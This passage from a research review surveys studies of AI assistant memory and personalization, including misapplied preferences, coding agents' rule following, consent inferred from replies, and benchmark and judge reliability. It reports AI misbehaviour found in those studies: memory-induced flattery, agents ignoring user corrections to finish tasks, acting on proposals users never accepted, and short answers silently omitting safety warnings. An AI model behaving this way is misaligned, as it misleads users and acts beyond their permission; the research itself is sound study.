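| Dropping memories unlike the request, average of several models (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% → 24.4% | Failures to use a helpful memory: 23.3% → 71.3% |
| Telling the model to be selective, Gemini 3 Pro (Yoon and colleagues) | 86.5% → 12.8% | Suitable preferences applied: 88.7% → 84.9% |
| Deciding in a separate step, Gemma-4-31B on BenchPreS (Jang and colleagues) | 9.44 → 1.06 out of 10 | Fulfilment: 8.23 → 8.22 out of 10 |
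| Subtracting the bias, Ministral-3-8B on RPEval (Jang and colleagues) | 5.37 → 4.94 out of 10 | Fulfilment: 6.51 → 6.81 out of 10 |

The first row comes from *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied memories from one part of a user's life that affect answers about another. Its filter kept only memories whose wording was similar enough to the request. This removed much of the misuse, but also most of the benefit of having a memory. A looser filter would presumably preserve more of the benefit but leave more misuse.

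They had more success when they kept every memory and sorted the list under headings such as health, finance and family. Misuse fell by 8.8 points on average, and failures to use a helpful memory fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. But sorting can't help much when the preference is already in the right category. Ana's love of detective stories belongs under "books" whether the novel is for her or for her father. Sorting also barely reduced flattery, where the failure rate stayed around 95%.

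Hu and colleagues tried five ways of checking or condensing memories after the search. The stronger ones raised scores on their benchmark by up to 20% but lowered scores on LoCoMo, a test of long conversations, by up to 8.5%. LoCoMo mainly tests whether a model can recall and reason about past events, so it doesn't directly measure how much these methods reduce preference following.

Telling the model to apply preferences selectively is the simplest remedy, but its effect varies widely. In Yoon and colleagues' test, such an instruction cut misuse by 19 to 74 points in four leading models and reduced suitable use by at most four points. *PairPref*'s stricter prompt helped far less with written answers. When Feng and colleagues tested a model on failures from a commercial assistant, telling it to judge whether each preference applied lowered the share of cases in which it handled every preference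 correctly from 48% to 13%. Perhaps such instructions work best when preferences are obviously unsuitable, such as a preference for jokes when the user is writing to a court.

**Deciding before answering.** Labeling preferences in a separate step has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks in the table. Jang and colleagues had the model label the preferences in one call, then use those labels to answer in a second. The first call doesn't mention an answer, so announcing one can't bias the labels. This requires an extra call for each request. The results were weaker on RPEval, where Gemma's leakage fell only from 8.30 to 5.23, probably in part because its labels there were less accurate to begin with.

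Feng and colleagues' method, RP-Reasoner, also works out what the user wants before answering. For each possible intention $i$, it considers how likely the user would be to write the request $q$, given the stored preferences $m$:

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m)$$

For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for audio to help with sleep. Someone who wanted energetic music would probably have worded the request differently, so the model should set the preference aside. The method has a language model rank the possible intentions on each of the two factors, then adds the ranks. It reduced the average severity of errors on RPEval by about a quarter and increased neglect only slightly.

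The researchers also report that the method resolved about 80% of the commercial assistant's failures. But even without the method, the model handled every preference correctly in 48% of those cases, compared with 73% when using it.

**Subtracting the bias.** The correction needs no second call, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and a set of labelled examples to estimate the shift. The examples must also resemble the requests the assistant will receive. Gemma's shift was 17 times as large on BenchPreS as on RPEval's plainly stated preferences, so a correction estimated on formal letters could make it neglect preferences elsewhere.

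### Learning from the people whose memories they are

All these remedies depend on someone deciding when a preference applies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 users to decide. They supplied requests and memories from their own ChatGPT accounts, along with recent events in their lives. For each request, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with the relevant memories and one without, and the participant chose between them. After quality checks, 821 judgements remained.

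When the prompt gave the model an ordinary instruction to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. When the prompt encouraged the model to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers chose pairs in which the memories made a substantial difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use, where memory may often change little.

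Automatic graders chose answers that used memories much more often than participants did. On the 291 pairs where participants strongly preferred one answer, they chose the one with memories 45% of the time. An LLM judge chose it 67% of the time, and an existing reward model 81%. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. Yoon and colleagues suggest that models over-apply preferences because their training rewards following them and seldom teaches restraint. Training on scores from graders like these could easily strengthen that habit, although neither study shows that current models acquired it this way.

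The researchers then built a reward model from the participants' judgements. A language model proposed features that might explain people's choices, such as whether the memories were relevant and whether the answer assumed too much about the user. A simple statistical model learned how much weight to give each of the 12 features. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by people who were not in its training data, compared with 59.6% for an LLM judge given the same criteria and 55% for always picking the answer without memory.

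It may not be possible to do much better on these data. When ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later, they chose the same side in only 74% of the cases where their original preference was strong. The reward model's advantage is smaller for some assistants' answers. For Gemini's answers, the reward model was right 75% of the time, while always choosing the version without memories would have been right 70.6% of the time.

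Nobody has yet used this reward model to train an assistant, so we don't know how that would affect misuse or how much it would weaken preference following. Its two largest weights favour more headings and longer answers, which have nothing to do with memory. An assistant trained on its scores might learn to write that way before it learned when to leave a preference out.

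## Preferences about working style and values

Users differ in whether they want the headings and extra length that the reward model favours. Such preferences about working style affect far more answers than a taste in books does. Ana's love of detective stories matters perhaps once a month, when she wants something to read. Her preference about length affects every answer she gets, so an assistant that misjudges it repeats the mistake several times a day.

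Working style also depends more on the task. Ana wants the conclusion first in a memo, but not in a condolence letter or a detective story. People often notice such a preference only when somebody goes against it. Few users would think of telling a coding assistant to delete its temporary files until it had left some behind. The evidence is therefore often a correction, such as "shorter, please", which doesn't show whether the user wants just this email, all emails or every answer to be shorter.

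### Having a rule and obeying it

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether corrections have a lasting effect on coding agents, which edit files and run programs on a user's behalf. The researchers took about two months of one person's work with such agents and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction from the user. They turned 19 of these into new tasks, left the correction out of the request, and wrote 29 checks on matters such as cleaning up, the order of work and style. Six models did the tasks with different kinds of help:

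| What the agent had from earlier corrections | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories found by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the rules in plain language | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, each with a stated scope and a check | 70.1% |

Even when given every rule, the agents failed nearly half of the checks. Some repeated a rule in their plan but didn't follow it in the finished work, or treated it as less important than completing the task. Removing the irrelevant rules made no real difference. The two plain-language conditions, with and without those rules, differed by about two verdicts out of 174 (six models, 29 checks each).

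The best condition uses software that records each user preference, where it applies and any exceptions. For example, if the user asks an agent to keep its reasons for workarounds in one project, the rule covers only that project. Where possible, the software also prepares a check that specifies what evidence to examine and what counts as a violation. If the agent's work fails the check, the agent must revise it.

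This condition adds scope and checking together, so it can't show which of them helps. A second experiment with simulated users separates their effects better. Selecting the rules that applied to a task reduced violations by 1 to 5 percentage points. Adding checking and revision reduced violations by another 15 to 16 points on one set of agent tasks, but by less than 3 on travel planning. Task scores hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues' full system still left at least one violation in 35% to 69% of rounds on that set of agent tasks, depending on the model.

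The original 29 checks all come from one user, so the percentages may not hold for other people. Some preferences are also much easier to check than others. Software can detect whether a temporary file still exists, but another language model has to judge whether an agent explained the important trade-offs.

### How much help, and when

Personal assistants also need to learn how much a user wants them to ask and how much to do unprompted. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 of these "interaction preferences", which cover how the assistant talks, how much of its reasoning it shows, how much it does on its own, and how it requests information and handles several topics at once.

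The four simulated users are based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American *The Office*, with names and places changed so that a model can't recognise them. Each user has 28 settings, one for work and one for personal life for each attribute. Across 99 sessions covering four months, the users react to what the assistant does but never name a setting. Five of the sessions are change events, in which the user revises one setting because of the consequences of something the assistant did. For example, a user whose assistant sent a message too early might want to approve such messages from then on.

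Without memory, the assistants chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Three systems that search stored conversations or notes did no better, at about 50%. A plain file of notes, which the assistant reads in full, raised accuracy to 59.2%. When the researchers told the models the right setting, they almost always chose it.

The search systems failed because they look for text on the same subject as the request, and a remark about working style is usually about a different subject. In one case, a user objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. A search found the old reminder but not the objection. In a sample of cases, the three search systems supplied an applicable preference in only 7 of 334, whereas the file supplied one in 60 of 111.

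The file also helped when preferences changed. Assistants that used it chose correctly both before and after a change 25.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% without memory. But they did worse with the file when a user's preferences at work differed from those in personal life. They got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% without memory. If the two choices were independent and each matched the overall accuracy with the file, both would be right about 35% of the time. In one case, a user asked in a personal session to handle one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and most of the models then followed it at work, where the user wanted related topics organised together.

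Assistants kept some habits even when they knew and chose the right setting. For five settings, including terse answers and hidden reasoning, only 60% of replies then followed the setting well, compared with 95% for the other 25 settings. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning, then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:". The users were simulated sitcom characters, though, who probably have more pronounced habits than most people.

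### Preferences that hold only in some contexts

People also adapt to particular colleagues, tools and places, so two contexts are a simplification. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants her drafts to focus on classical methods when she writes with Dr. Chen, because of earlier disagreements, and to embrace computational methods when she writes with Dr. Park, who advocates them. If an assistant averaged these preferences, its drafts would satisfy neither collaborator.

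The benchmark has 756 histories, each with eight earlier sessions and a new request. The user names the context in each request and reveals the preference gradually, through feedback on the model's answers. The model must then infer what the user will want this time. A grader splits the true preference and the model's guess into separate points. Precision is the share of guessed points that are right, and recall is the share of true points that the guess includes.

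Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, with a precision of 49.1% and a recall of 64.6%. When it was given only the sessions from the right context, these rose to 69.6% and 84.5%, and the other models improved by similar amounts. Much of the difficulty was therefore in choosing which sessions to learn from. Kim and colleagues examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst guesses and found that 86% came from the wrong context.

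The models unexpectedly did best when a preference had changed over time. In those histories the relevant sessions tend to come last, and the models gave more weight to recent sessions, as they did when users reversed a preference in PrefEval. But the latest session could mislead an assistant if Ana wrote to her manager this morning and is writing to a bereaved colleague this afternoon. A note such as "prefers the conclusion first in memos" is more useful than "prefers the conclusion first" because it records where the preference applies.

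### What one "yes" should count for

Sometimes the assistant proposes a preference and the user doesn't object. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether assistants can distinguish such proposals from preferences the user has agreed to. In one scenario, the assistant accepts an invitation and says it will accept future ones whenever the user's calendar is free. One version of the user makes that the default, while another ignores it and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. When a colleague sends an invitation months later, the assistant should accept it for the first user but ask the second. Each of the 24 combinations of model and memory handled both versions correctly in at most 23% of such pairs.

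Real users seldom explicitly accept an assistant's proposal. In a collection of real chats containing 395 such proposals, users explicitly accepted 7% and ignored 24%. For another 41%, they carried on with the proposed activity without saying that they agreed. For instance, an assistant offers to register a user for in-person sessions, now and in future, and the user replies "Email me the schedule and the address."

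The next table shows how often three memory systems recorded a proposal as a general preference, among the memories they kept:

| Memory system | Explicit yes | Yes, with a limit | Carried on | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 83% | 42% | 22% | 10% |
| MemOS | 57% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| LangMem | 84% | 90% | 79% | 77% |
| Average | 75% | 51% | 35% | 30% |

The first column mostly doesn't show a fault, because those users had agreed to a standing arrangement, for example by saying "Always do that for me". The other columns are more worrying, especially the second, where the user had stated a limit. But LangMem raises the averages considerably, because it recorded a general preference almost regardless of what the user said. Without it, the average is about 14% when users carried on and 6% when they ignored the proposal.

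Bayes' rule helps explain why these replies should count as different amounts of evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Ana wants the assistant to accept every invitation when she is free, and a 70% chance that she wants it to accept only this one. She is about equally likely to say "Send me the address" either way, so the first chance stays near 30%. If she is 20 times as likely to say "always do that" when she wants every such invitation accepted, the odds rise from 3:7 to 60:7, a chance of about 90%.

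The assistant must then decide whether to act or ask. If $p$ is the chance that Ana wants the action, $L$ the harm of acting against her wishes and $c$ the nuisance of a question, acting without asking is better when

$$(1-p)\,L < c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a mistaken acceptance is five times as bad as asking the user a question, the assistant can accept without asking when it is 90% sure. If the mistake would lose the user a non-refundable deposit, and is a hundred times as bad as asking, the assistant would need to be 99% sure.

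This calculation can't establish permission, though. Chen and colleagues point out that a user who dislikes sales pitches hasn't authorised an assistant to reject them. Even if there is no doubt what Ana thinks of a salesman, the assistant needs her permission to reply in her name. Unless she says more, the assistant should therefore treat one "yes" as permission for the action under discussion and only as weak evidence of a lasting preference.

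But an assistant that reads every "yes" so narrowly will keep asking for confirmation. In one test of a complete personal assistant, memory reduced unnecessary requests for confirmation by 24 points but increased how often it acted on proposals the user had ignored by 14 points. A better compromise is a ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. With LangMem and a Qwen model, adding a ledger and checks before important actions raised the share of pairs handled correctly from 21% to 51%.

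### When short answers leave out a warning

Assistants can take even an explicit general preference too far. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about subjects such as health, money and safety. Each question has two or three critical points that could change the decision or protect the user. In one, a user with a portable generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator in the rain. One critical point is never to run it indoors or in the garage, because of carbon monoxide.

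The researcher kept the question the same and changed the assistant's memory. In one condition, the memory included "Prefers short, simple answers". In another, the user had said in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms, and the model wrote its own notes about this. The first three columns of figures show how often an answer missed at least one critical point. The last shows how often a model picked an option without explaining the trade-off, on 20 questions that depend on the user's values.

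| Model | No such memory | Stated wish for short answers | Trait noted by the model | Chose for the user, with the stated wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 14% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 16% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 9% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 7% | 3% |

With the stated wish, 78% to 96% of the answers that left out a point gave no sign that anything was missing. The user could check every sentence and find it true. Without such a memory, the models chose for the user only 0% to 3% of the time. The evidence about noted traits is weaker, because only DeepSeek showed a clear increase over the same unrelated chat without the remark.

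Short answers can still include warnings. Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38 when the user's wish for short answers was stated, but its answer to the generator question still said in 23 words that the machine should stand at least 20 feet from the house. Across the models and several kinds of memory, length explained most of the increase in missed critical points. Answers with such a memory missed a critical point 14 percentage points more often than answers without one, but only 3 points more often when compared with answers of the same length.

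Cahyono tried two remedies on a harder version, in which the user was anxious, preferred short answers and asked the model to keep it simple. The first was an instruction to keep critical information and mention any omissions. It made most of the gaps visible but restored less of the content, and Gemini's answers still missed a critical point 58% of the time, down from 68%. In the second, the model listed the essential points without seeing the user's profile, then wrote the short answer around them. This lowered Gemini's rate to 44% and DeepSeek's from 47% to 19%.

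It isn't clear how much harm the omissions do. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from the answers, its plans were about equally good in nearly every condition, probably because it already knew most of what was missing. A person who has never used a generator may not know those things. A language model also wrote the critical points, and the only person who reviewed them was not an expert in the subjects. Even so, a preference for short answers is about form, and few people who express it would want an assistant to leave out a warning about carbon monoxide.

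### Inferring values from choices and conversation

When models chose for the user, the questions depended on values, which are harder to learn than a preferred length. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that has learned the patient's value will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned a preference for family doctors will recommend those instead.

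The benchmark deliberately pairs each value with a surface feature. It shows a model 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always prefers an option with one value and feature to an option with another value and feature. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is just and writes informally. The test then swaps the features, so the model has to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally or a just one that writes formally. Across nine models, the prediction followed the value only 30% of the time, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

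A score below 50% isn't simply an error, because the underlying value and formality explain the user's choices equally well, and some people do care about formality in their working style. Stronger evidence of a problem is that every model stayed below 50% even when Ashkinaze and colleagues told it to follow the underlying value. An assistant that learns from such choices will often apply the wrong preference to new cases.

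Conversation gives an assistant more information about a user. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) had 20 people, mostly in their early twenties, chat casually with a bot for several weeks and fill in a standard questionnaire covering 19 values. A language model then answered the questionnaire for each person using only the chats. Its answers agreed moderately with the participants' own, but it tended to overestimate self-direction (the wish to think and act independently) and underestimate tradition. When participants compared unlabelled charts of the two sets of answers, 15 of the 20 preferred the chart based on their own.

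The model did better at answering questions on people's behalf. Participants rated, from 0% to 100%, how much answers to questions about wealth, community and their personal lives sounded like them. Answers based on their chats averaged 77%, those based on their questionnaires 73%, and those from a deliberately opposite character 35%. But even convincing answers can be based on only part of a person's life. One participant observed that if she kept talking about her job, the bot's impression of her would come only from her job.

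The conversation may also change the user's values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults either to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or to read a fixed AI-written answer to it. The study reports that conversation temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. If an assistant recorded Ana's values straight after such a conversation, it might capture a temporary effect of its own advice.

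### From knowing values to flattery

An assistant that knows what Ana values can also tell her what she wants to hear. *PersistBench* (2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy when it comes from stored beliefs or attributes. Hu and colleagues add a form that concerns values directly, in which the model always takes the user's side in moral or social dilemmas. In an extreme case from PRISK, reversing the user's preferences usually reversed the model's verdict.

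Decision theory offers a way to separate legitimate personalisation from flattery. The expected value of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the chance of each outcome and $u(o)$ is how much that outcome matters. Suppose Ana is thinking of leaving her job to open a bookshop. If she values independence, the assistant can reasonably give more weight to being her own boss, which is part of $u$. Her values have no bearing on the chance that the shop survives its first two years, which is part of $P$. An assistant that becomes more optimistic about the shop because she would enjoy running it is flattering her. In a quarrel with her sister, even $u$ isn't Ana's alone, because the outcome matters to her sister too.

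Studies disagree about how often memory leads to flattery. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 American students, then tested how readily models approved of the user's behaviour when giving personal advice. A memory profile of the user increased approval by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that flattery failures rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it.

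By contrast, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested whether models agreed with users' wrong answers to difficult exam questions. The users' opinions lowered most models' accuracy, but for eight of the nine models, personalisation made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the user. Advice about a quarrel leaves more room to be kind to the person asking than an exam question with a definite answer, which may explain much of the disagreement between the studies, though they also used different models and kinds of user information.

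Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout became more approving even after conversations unrelated to the user, so knowledge of the user isn't the only cause of flattery. Jain and colleagues' results on political explanations relate more directly to values. Models mirrored the user's views more only when they could infer those views accurately, so better inference of values could make this kind of flattery worse.

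### Advising from inferred values

The best argument for using inferred values is that advice needs some values. If Ana asks whether to take the train or fly, a recommendation has to weigh cost, time, comfort and carbon emissions. An assistant that ignores what it knows about her falls back on weights that suit an average user or come from its training, so its advice still isn't neutral. Setting out every trade-off would avoid this, but Ana asked for short answers. Inferred values can also help where a user has never stated a preference, such as when choosing washing powder for someone who avoids cosmetics tested on animals.

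However, the inferences are only moderately accurate and depend on what the user happened to discuss. Mistakes about values also affect more kinds of advice than mistakes about taste. If an assistant wrongly believes that Ana puts independence above security, it could affect the advice she gets on work, insurance and marriage, whereas a mistaken belief that she likes jazz would mostly lead to poor music recommendations. If its answers never mention the belief, she has no reason to correct it. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to deceive or misdirect them, and 17 of their 20 participants worried about companies using such technology.

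The assistant should rely less on an inferred value when a mistake would matter more. It can choose a cruelty-free shampoo without comment, since a wrong guess would do Ana little harm. If she is choosing between two kinds of life insurance, it should explain the trade-off and ask what matters to her. For decisions of moderate importance, it can state its assumption: "I've put the train first because you seem to care about emissions. Flying is two hours faster."

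If the assistant states its assumption, Ana can reject it, but she may also come to believe it. The students who explained their taste in jam changed their ratings, and someone who is repeatedly told that she cares about emissions may start to describe herself that way. The assistant has less influence on Ana's answer if it asks which matters more to her on this trip before telling her what she values.

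## Scoring open-ended recommendations

Suppose Ana asks her assistant for three films to watch on Friday. Judging its answer is harder than checking whether a reply about New Orleans mentions jazz clubs. Hundreds of lists would suit her about equally well, so researchers can't write down the right answer in advance. A list of popular films might also suit her by luck, which wouldn't show that the assistant had used its notes. Only Ana can settle whether a list suits her, but in most benchmarks the user is fictional, so researchers can't ask them.

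### Two film lists

Suppose the notes include "would rather watch a short mystery than a long drama". One reply might begin "Since you like short mysteries, here are three films for you" and then list *Seven Samurai*, *Ran* and *Tokyo Story*, all dramas of more than two hours. Another might list, without comment, *Laura*, *The Lady Vanishes* and *Zero Focus*, all mysteries of less than 100 minutes.

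*Towards Natural Personalization* provides a rule that rewards mention and another that rewards fit. On RealPref's awareness scale, a reply gets 1 if it never mentions the preference, 3 if it states the preference correctly but is otherwise generic, and 4 if it also builds the preference into the answer. On the alignment scale, a reply gets 1 if the user prefers one thing to another and it suggests only the other, and 4 if it suggests the preferred thing. A third scale covers general usefulness. Scored by hand, the replies come out like this:

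| Reply | Awareness (mention) | Alignment (fit) | Usefulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names her taste, suggests long dramas | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Suggests short mysteries without comment | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| The same mysteries, with "Since you like short mysteries" added | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

If the score counted only whether a response mentions Ana's preferences, a list of long dramas that mentions them would beat a list of mysteries that doesn't. Even with an averaged score, adding one sentence that mentions them raises the score by a full point, although Ana would watch the same films.

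The researchers assume that a model that has learned a preference will mention it when applying it. The awareness scale therefore helps to distinguish a list based on Ana's notes from one that matches her taste by luck. A mention also gives her a chance to correct the assistant. But the scale is a poor measure of how good the films are.

PrefEval uses four yes-or-no checks to score whether a reply fits the user's preferences. If a user prefers short mysteries, a reply that acknowledges this but recommends long dramas fails. A helpful list that follows the preference without mentioning it passes. A generic list that happened to contain three short mysteries would also pass.

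Explicitly mentioning a user's details in a reply seems to affect people's ratings much less than those of some LLM judges. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, three annotators and five language models compared generic replies with personalised ones on a five-point scale. The annotators' ratings of replies with and without such mentions differed by only 0.03 points. Several open-weight models rated replies with mentions higher. GPT-5.4 was close to the annotators, rating them 0.07 points lower, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower.

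Models that mentioned users' details more often in their own replies also tended to reward such mentions more when acting as judges. The correlation was 0.90, but this is a rough estimate because it is based on only five models. A developer who uses a model to grade its own replies may therefore mistake its habits for good qualities.

### Formats that give the answer away

Multiple choice removes the need for a judge, but the options can reveal the answer. For example, one RealPref user would rather dance than go to the gym. When she asks how to stay active, the options are community dance events, gym classes several nights a week, a daily home workout programme and a weightlifting schedule. Three of the four are routines, so a model could pick dancing as the odd one out without knowing anything about her. RealPref treats this as unavoidable for negative preferences, because every wrong option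 has to contain something the user dislikes.

Their true-or-false items ask the model about only one option, as in "Do you think joining local community dance events would be the one for me?" The option is right in half of the items and wrong in the rest, so a model that always agrees scores 50%.

All the models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing in multiple choice, and their scores were close together. Their true-or-false scores were generally lower and nearer to chance, which is 50%. In repeated runs on 30% of the items, GPT-5 mini got 81.5% of the true-or-false questions right and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 67.9%.

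Free-text answers separated the GPT-5 models from the other models much more clearly than either of the other formats did. This is partly because a model that can recognise a suitable option may still not use the user's preference when writing its own answer. True-or-false questions are better for testing whether a model can recognise what suits the user.

### Blind tests

A blind test measures how well a model can guess the answers from the questions and options alone. Without seeing any conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 56.3% of RealPref's multiple-choice questions right, which is more than twice the chance rate, and 54.6% of its true-or-false questions, which is close to chance.

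PrefEval's multiple-choice questions have the same fault. In the PACIFIC study, Zhao and colleagues gave a model 200 of them without stating any preference, and it got 46.25% right, compared with the 25% expected by chance. PrefEval's requests are meant to make a generic answer wrong, but this evidently works less well when the model can compare four options.

The model's accuracy rose 21 points, to 67.5%, when the researchers gave it five preferences not directly related to the question, although they describe this improvement as slight. Several distinctive tastes together may have led the model to choose less conventional options, but the researchers didn't test this.

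The blind score changes what an ordinary score means. Suppose a model uses the preference correctly on a share $k$ of the items and does no better than the blind score $b$ on the rest. Then

$$\text{score} = k + (1-k)\,b, \quad\text{so}\quad k = \frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b}$$

The six older models that took PrefEval's multiple-choice test after about 3,000 tokens of conversation scored between 42% and 74%. If $b$ is 0.4625, the best of them used the preference on about 52% of the items. Correcting only for random guessing would give 65%. The weakest model scored no better than the blind score, so its result is not evidence that it used the preference. These estimates are rough because blind scores differ between models, and each model should take its own blind test.

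Zhao and colleagues required each question in their own dataset to have at least one wrong option that looks attractive until the model learns the preference, and the blind score was close to chance. Researchers can also discard every question that a model answers correctly without the preference, but this can push the blind score below chance, as probably happened with HorizonBench.

The same check works for free text. Researchers can have the assistant write Ana's film list without her notes and grade it as usual. The percentage of these lists that pass shows how often a list suits her by luck.

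### When the judge is wrong

People are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of free-text replies, so PrefEval uses a language model as the judge. The judge gets a separate prompt, with definitions and examples, for each of the four checks. In a manual review, Zhao and colleagues found that the judge got 5% of gradings wrong.

Suppose the judge wrongly fails 5% of good replies and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. If $t$ is the true share of good replies, the reported share is

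$$0.95\,t + 0.05\,(1-t) = 0.05 + 0.9\,t$$

The judge made ten errors in 200 gradings, a rate of 5%. At that rate, a model that follows 10% of preferences scores 14%, and one that follows 90% scores 86%. The errors move scores toward 50% but don't change the order of the models. The true error rate is uncertain, since ten errors in 200 gradings are compatible with anything from about 2.5% to 9%.

The two kinds of error are probably not equally common. A judge that passed 5% of bad replies would give a model a score of about 5% even if all its replies were bad. Some of PrefEval's scores were close to zero, so its judge must have passed fewer than 5% of bad replies, at least for those models.

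Errors that depend on how a reply looks are more serious, because they can change the ranking. Suppose assistant A's lists suit users 50% of the time and always name the user's taste, while assistant B's lists suit users 55% of the time and never name it. The judge passes 95% of the good lists from both, but it passes 20% of the bad lists that name the taste and only 5% of the bad lists that don't. A then scores 57.5% and B scores 54.5%, so the worse assistant ranks higher. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the judge's errors on the two kinds of list, because its overall error rate wouldn't show the difference.

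RealPref's judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also agreed well with people. On 100 replies, its scores correlated with a human grader's at 0.88 for awareness, 0.89 for alignment and 0.85 for usefulness. Two human graders had first practised with the same written criteria, and all the human checkers were contributors to the project. The judge and the human grader both read the preference before scoring, so the correlations show that they interpreted the criteria similarly, but not whether a user would have liked the replies.

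### Judging on someone else's behalf

Automated judges usually agree with people when the question is narrow. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone for a user, and its judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of individual criteria. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science students read a user's profile and chose the more personalised and useful of two replies. The judge agreed with the students' majority choice 90% of the time.

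Neither study asked the users themselves. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did, with 47 listeners at Spotify. GPT-4.1 summarised each person's last 90 days of listening and used the summary to judge three episodes from each of two recommendation systems. The listeners, who didn't know which system was which, rated the same episodes and said which set suited them better.

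*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made a similar comparison, with the 87 people who judged answers to their own requests. The table shows how often the judges agreed with outsiders in the first two studies and with users in the other two:

| The judge's question | Whose verdict it was compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the result meet this criterion? (*iPrefBench*) | Outside annotators | 95.7% |
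| Which reply is more personalised and useful? (*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*) | Majority of outside annotators | 90% |
| Which podcast list suits this listener? (Fabbri and colleagues) | The listener | 66% |
| Which answer would this user rather get? (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | The user | 58%–60% |

The studies used different tasks and models, so the switch from annotators to users can't explain the whole drop. But high agreement with annotators is a poor guide to agreement with users. In the last study, the judges did little better than they would have by always choosing the answer without memories.

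The podcast judge agreed with listeners on 75% of individual episodes, compared with 66% of lists. However, a judge that approved every episode would also score well if listeners liked most of them. On a measure that allows for this, where 0.5 is chance, the judge scored 0.64. In 17% of cases, it approved an episode that the listener didn't think was a good match. It also declared too few ties between the two lists, with one compared to the listeners' eight. With only 47 listeners, the true rate of agreement on lists could be from about 52% to 78%.

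Users aren't perfectly consistent either. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people stood by 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. Suppose each person has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability $a$, independently each time. Then

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.74, \quad\text{so}\quad a \approx 0.85$$

On that assumption, a judge that knew the settled preference would match about 85% of the strong verdicts. Inconsistent users therefore explain only part of the gap between the LLM judges and a perfect score.

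People also have trouble rating conversations on a user's behalf. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers read 200 conversations about films and rated them from the point of view of the person seeking a recommendation. The researchers measured how far a single worker's rating reflected differences between the conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.22 for novelty.

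Averaging the ratings of about five workers raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.59. But the study didn't collect the opinion of the person seeking the film, so the workers could agree with one another and all be wrong about that person. Their ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system also rose and fell together, so these ratings seem mostly to reflect one general impression.

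Judging answers from someone else's perspective is also tiring. In a small study in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared coding answers on behalf of an invented user, and some admitted to skimming the longest ones. Pairs of annotators agreed only 40% of the time on requests tailored to the user.

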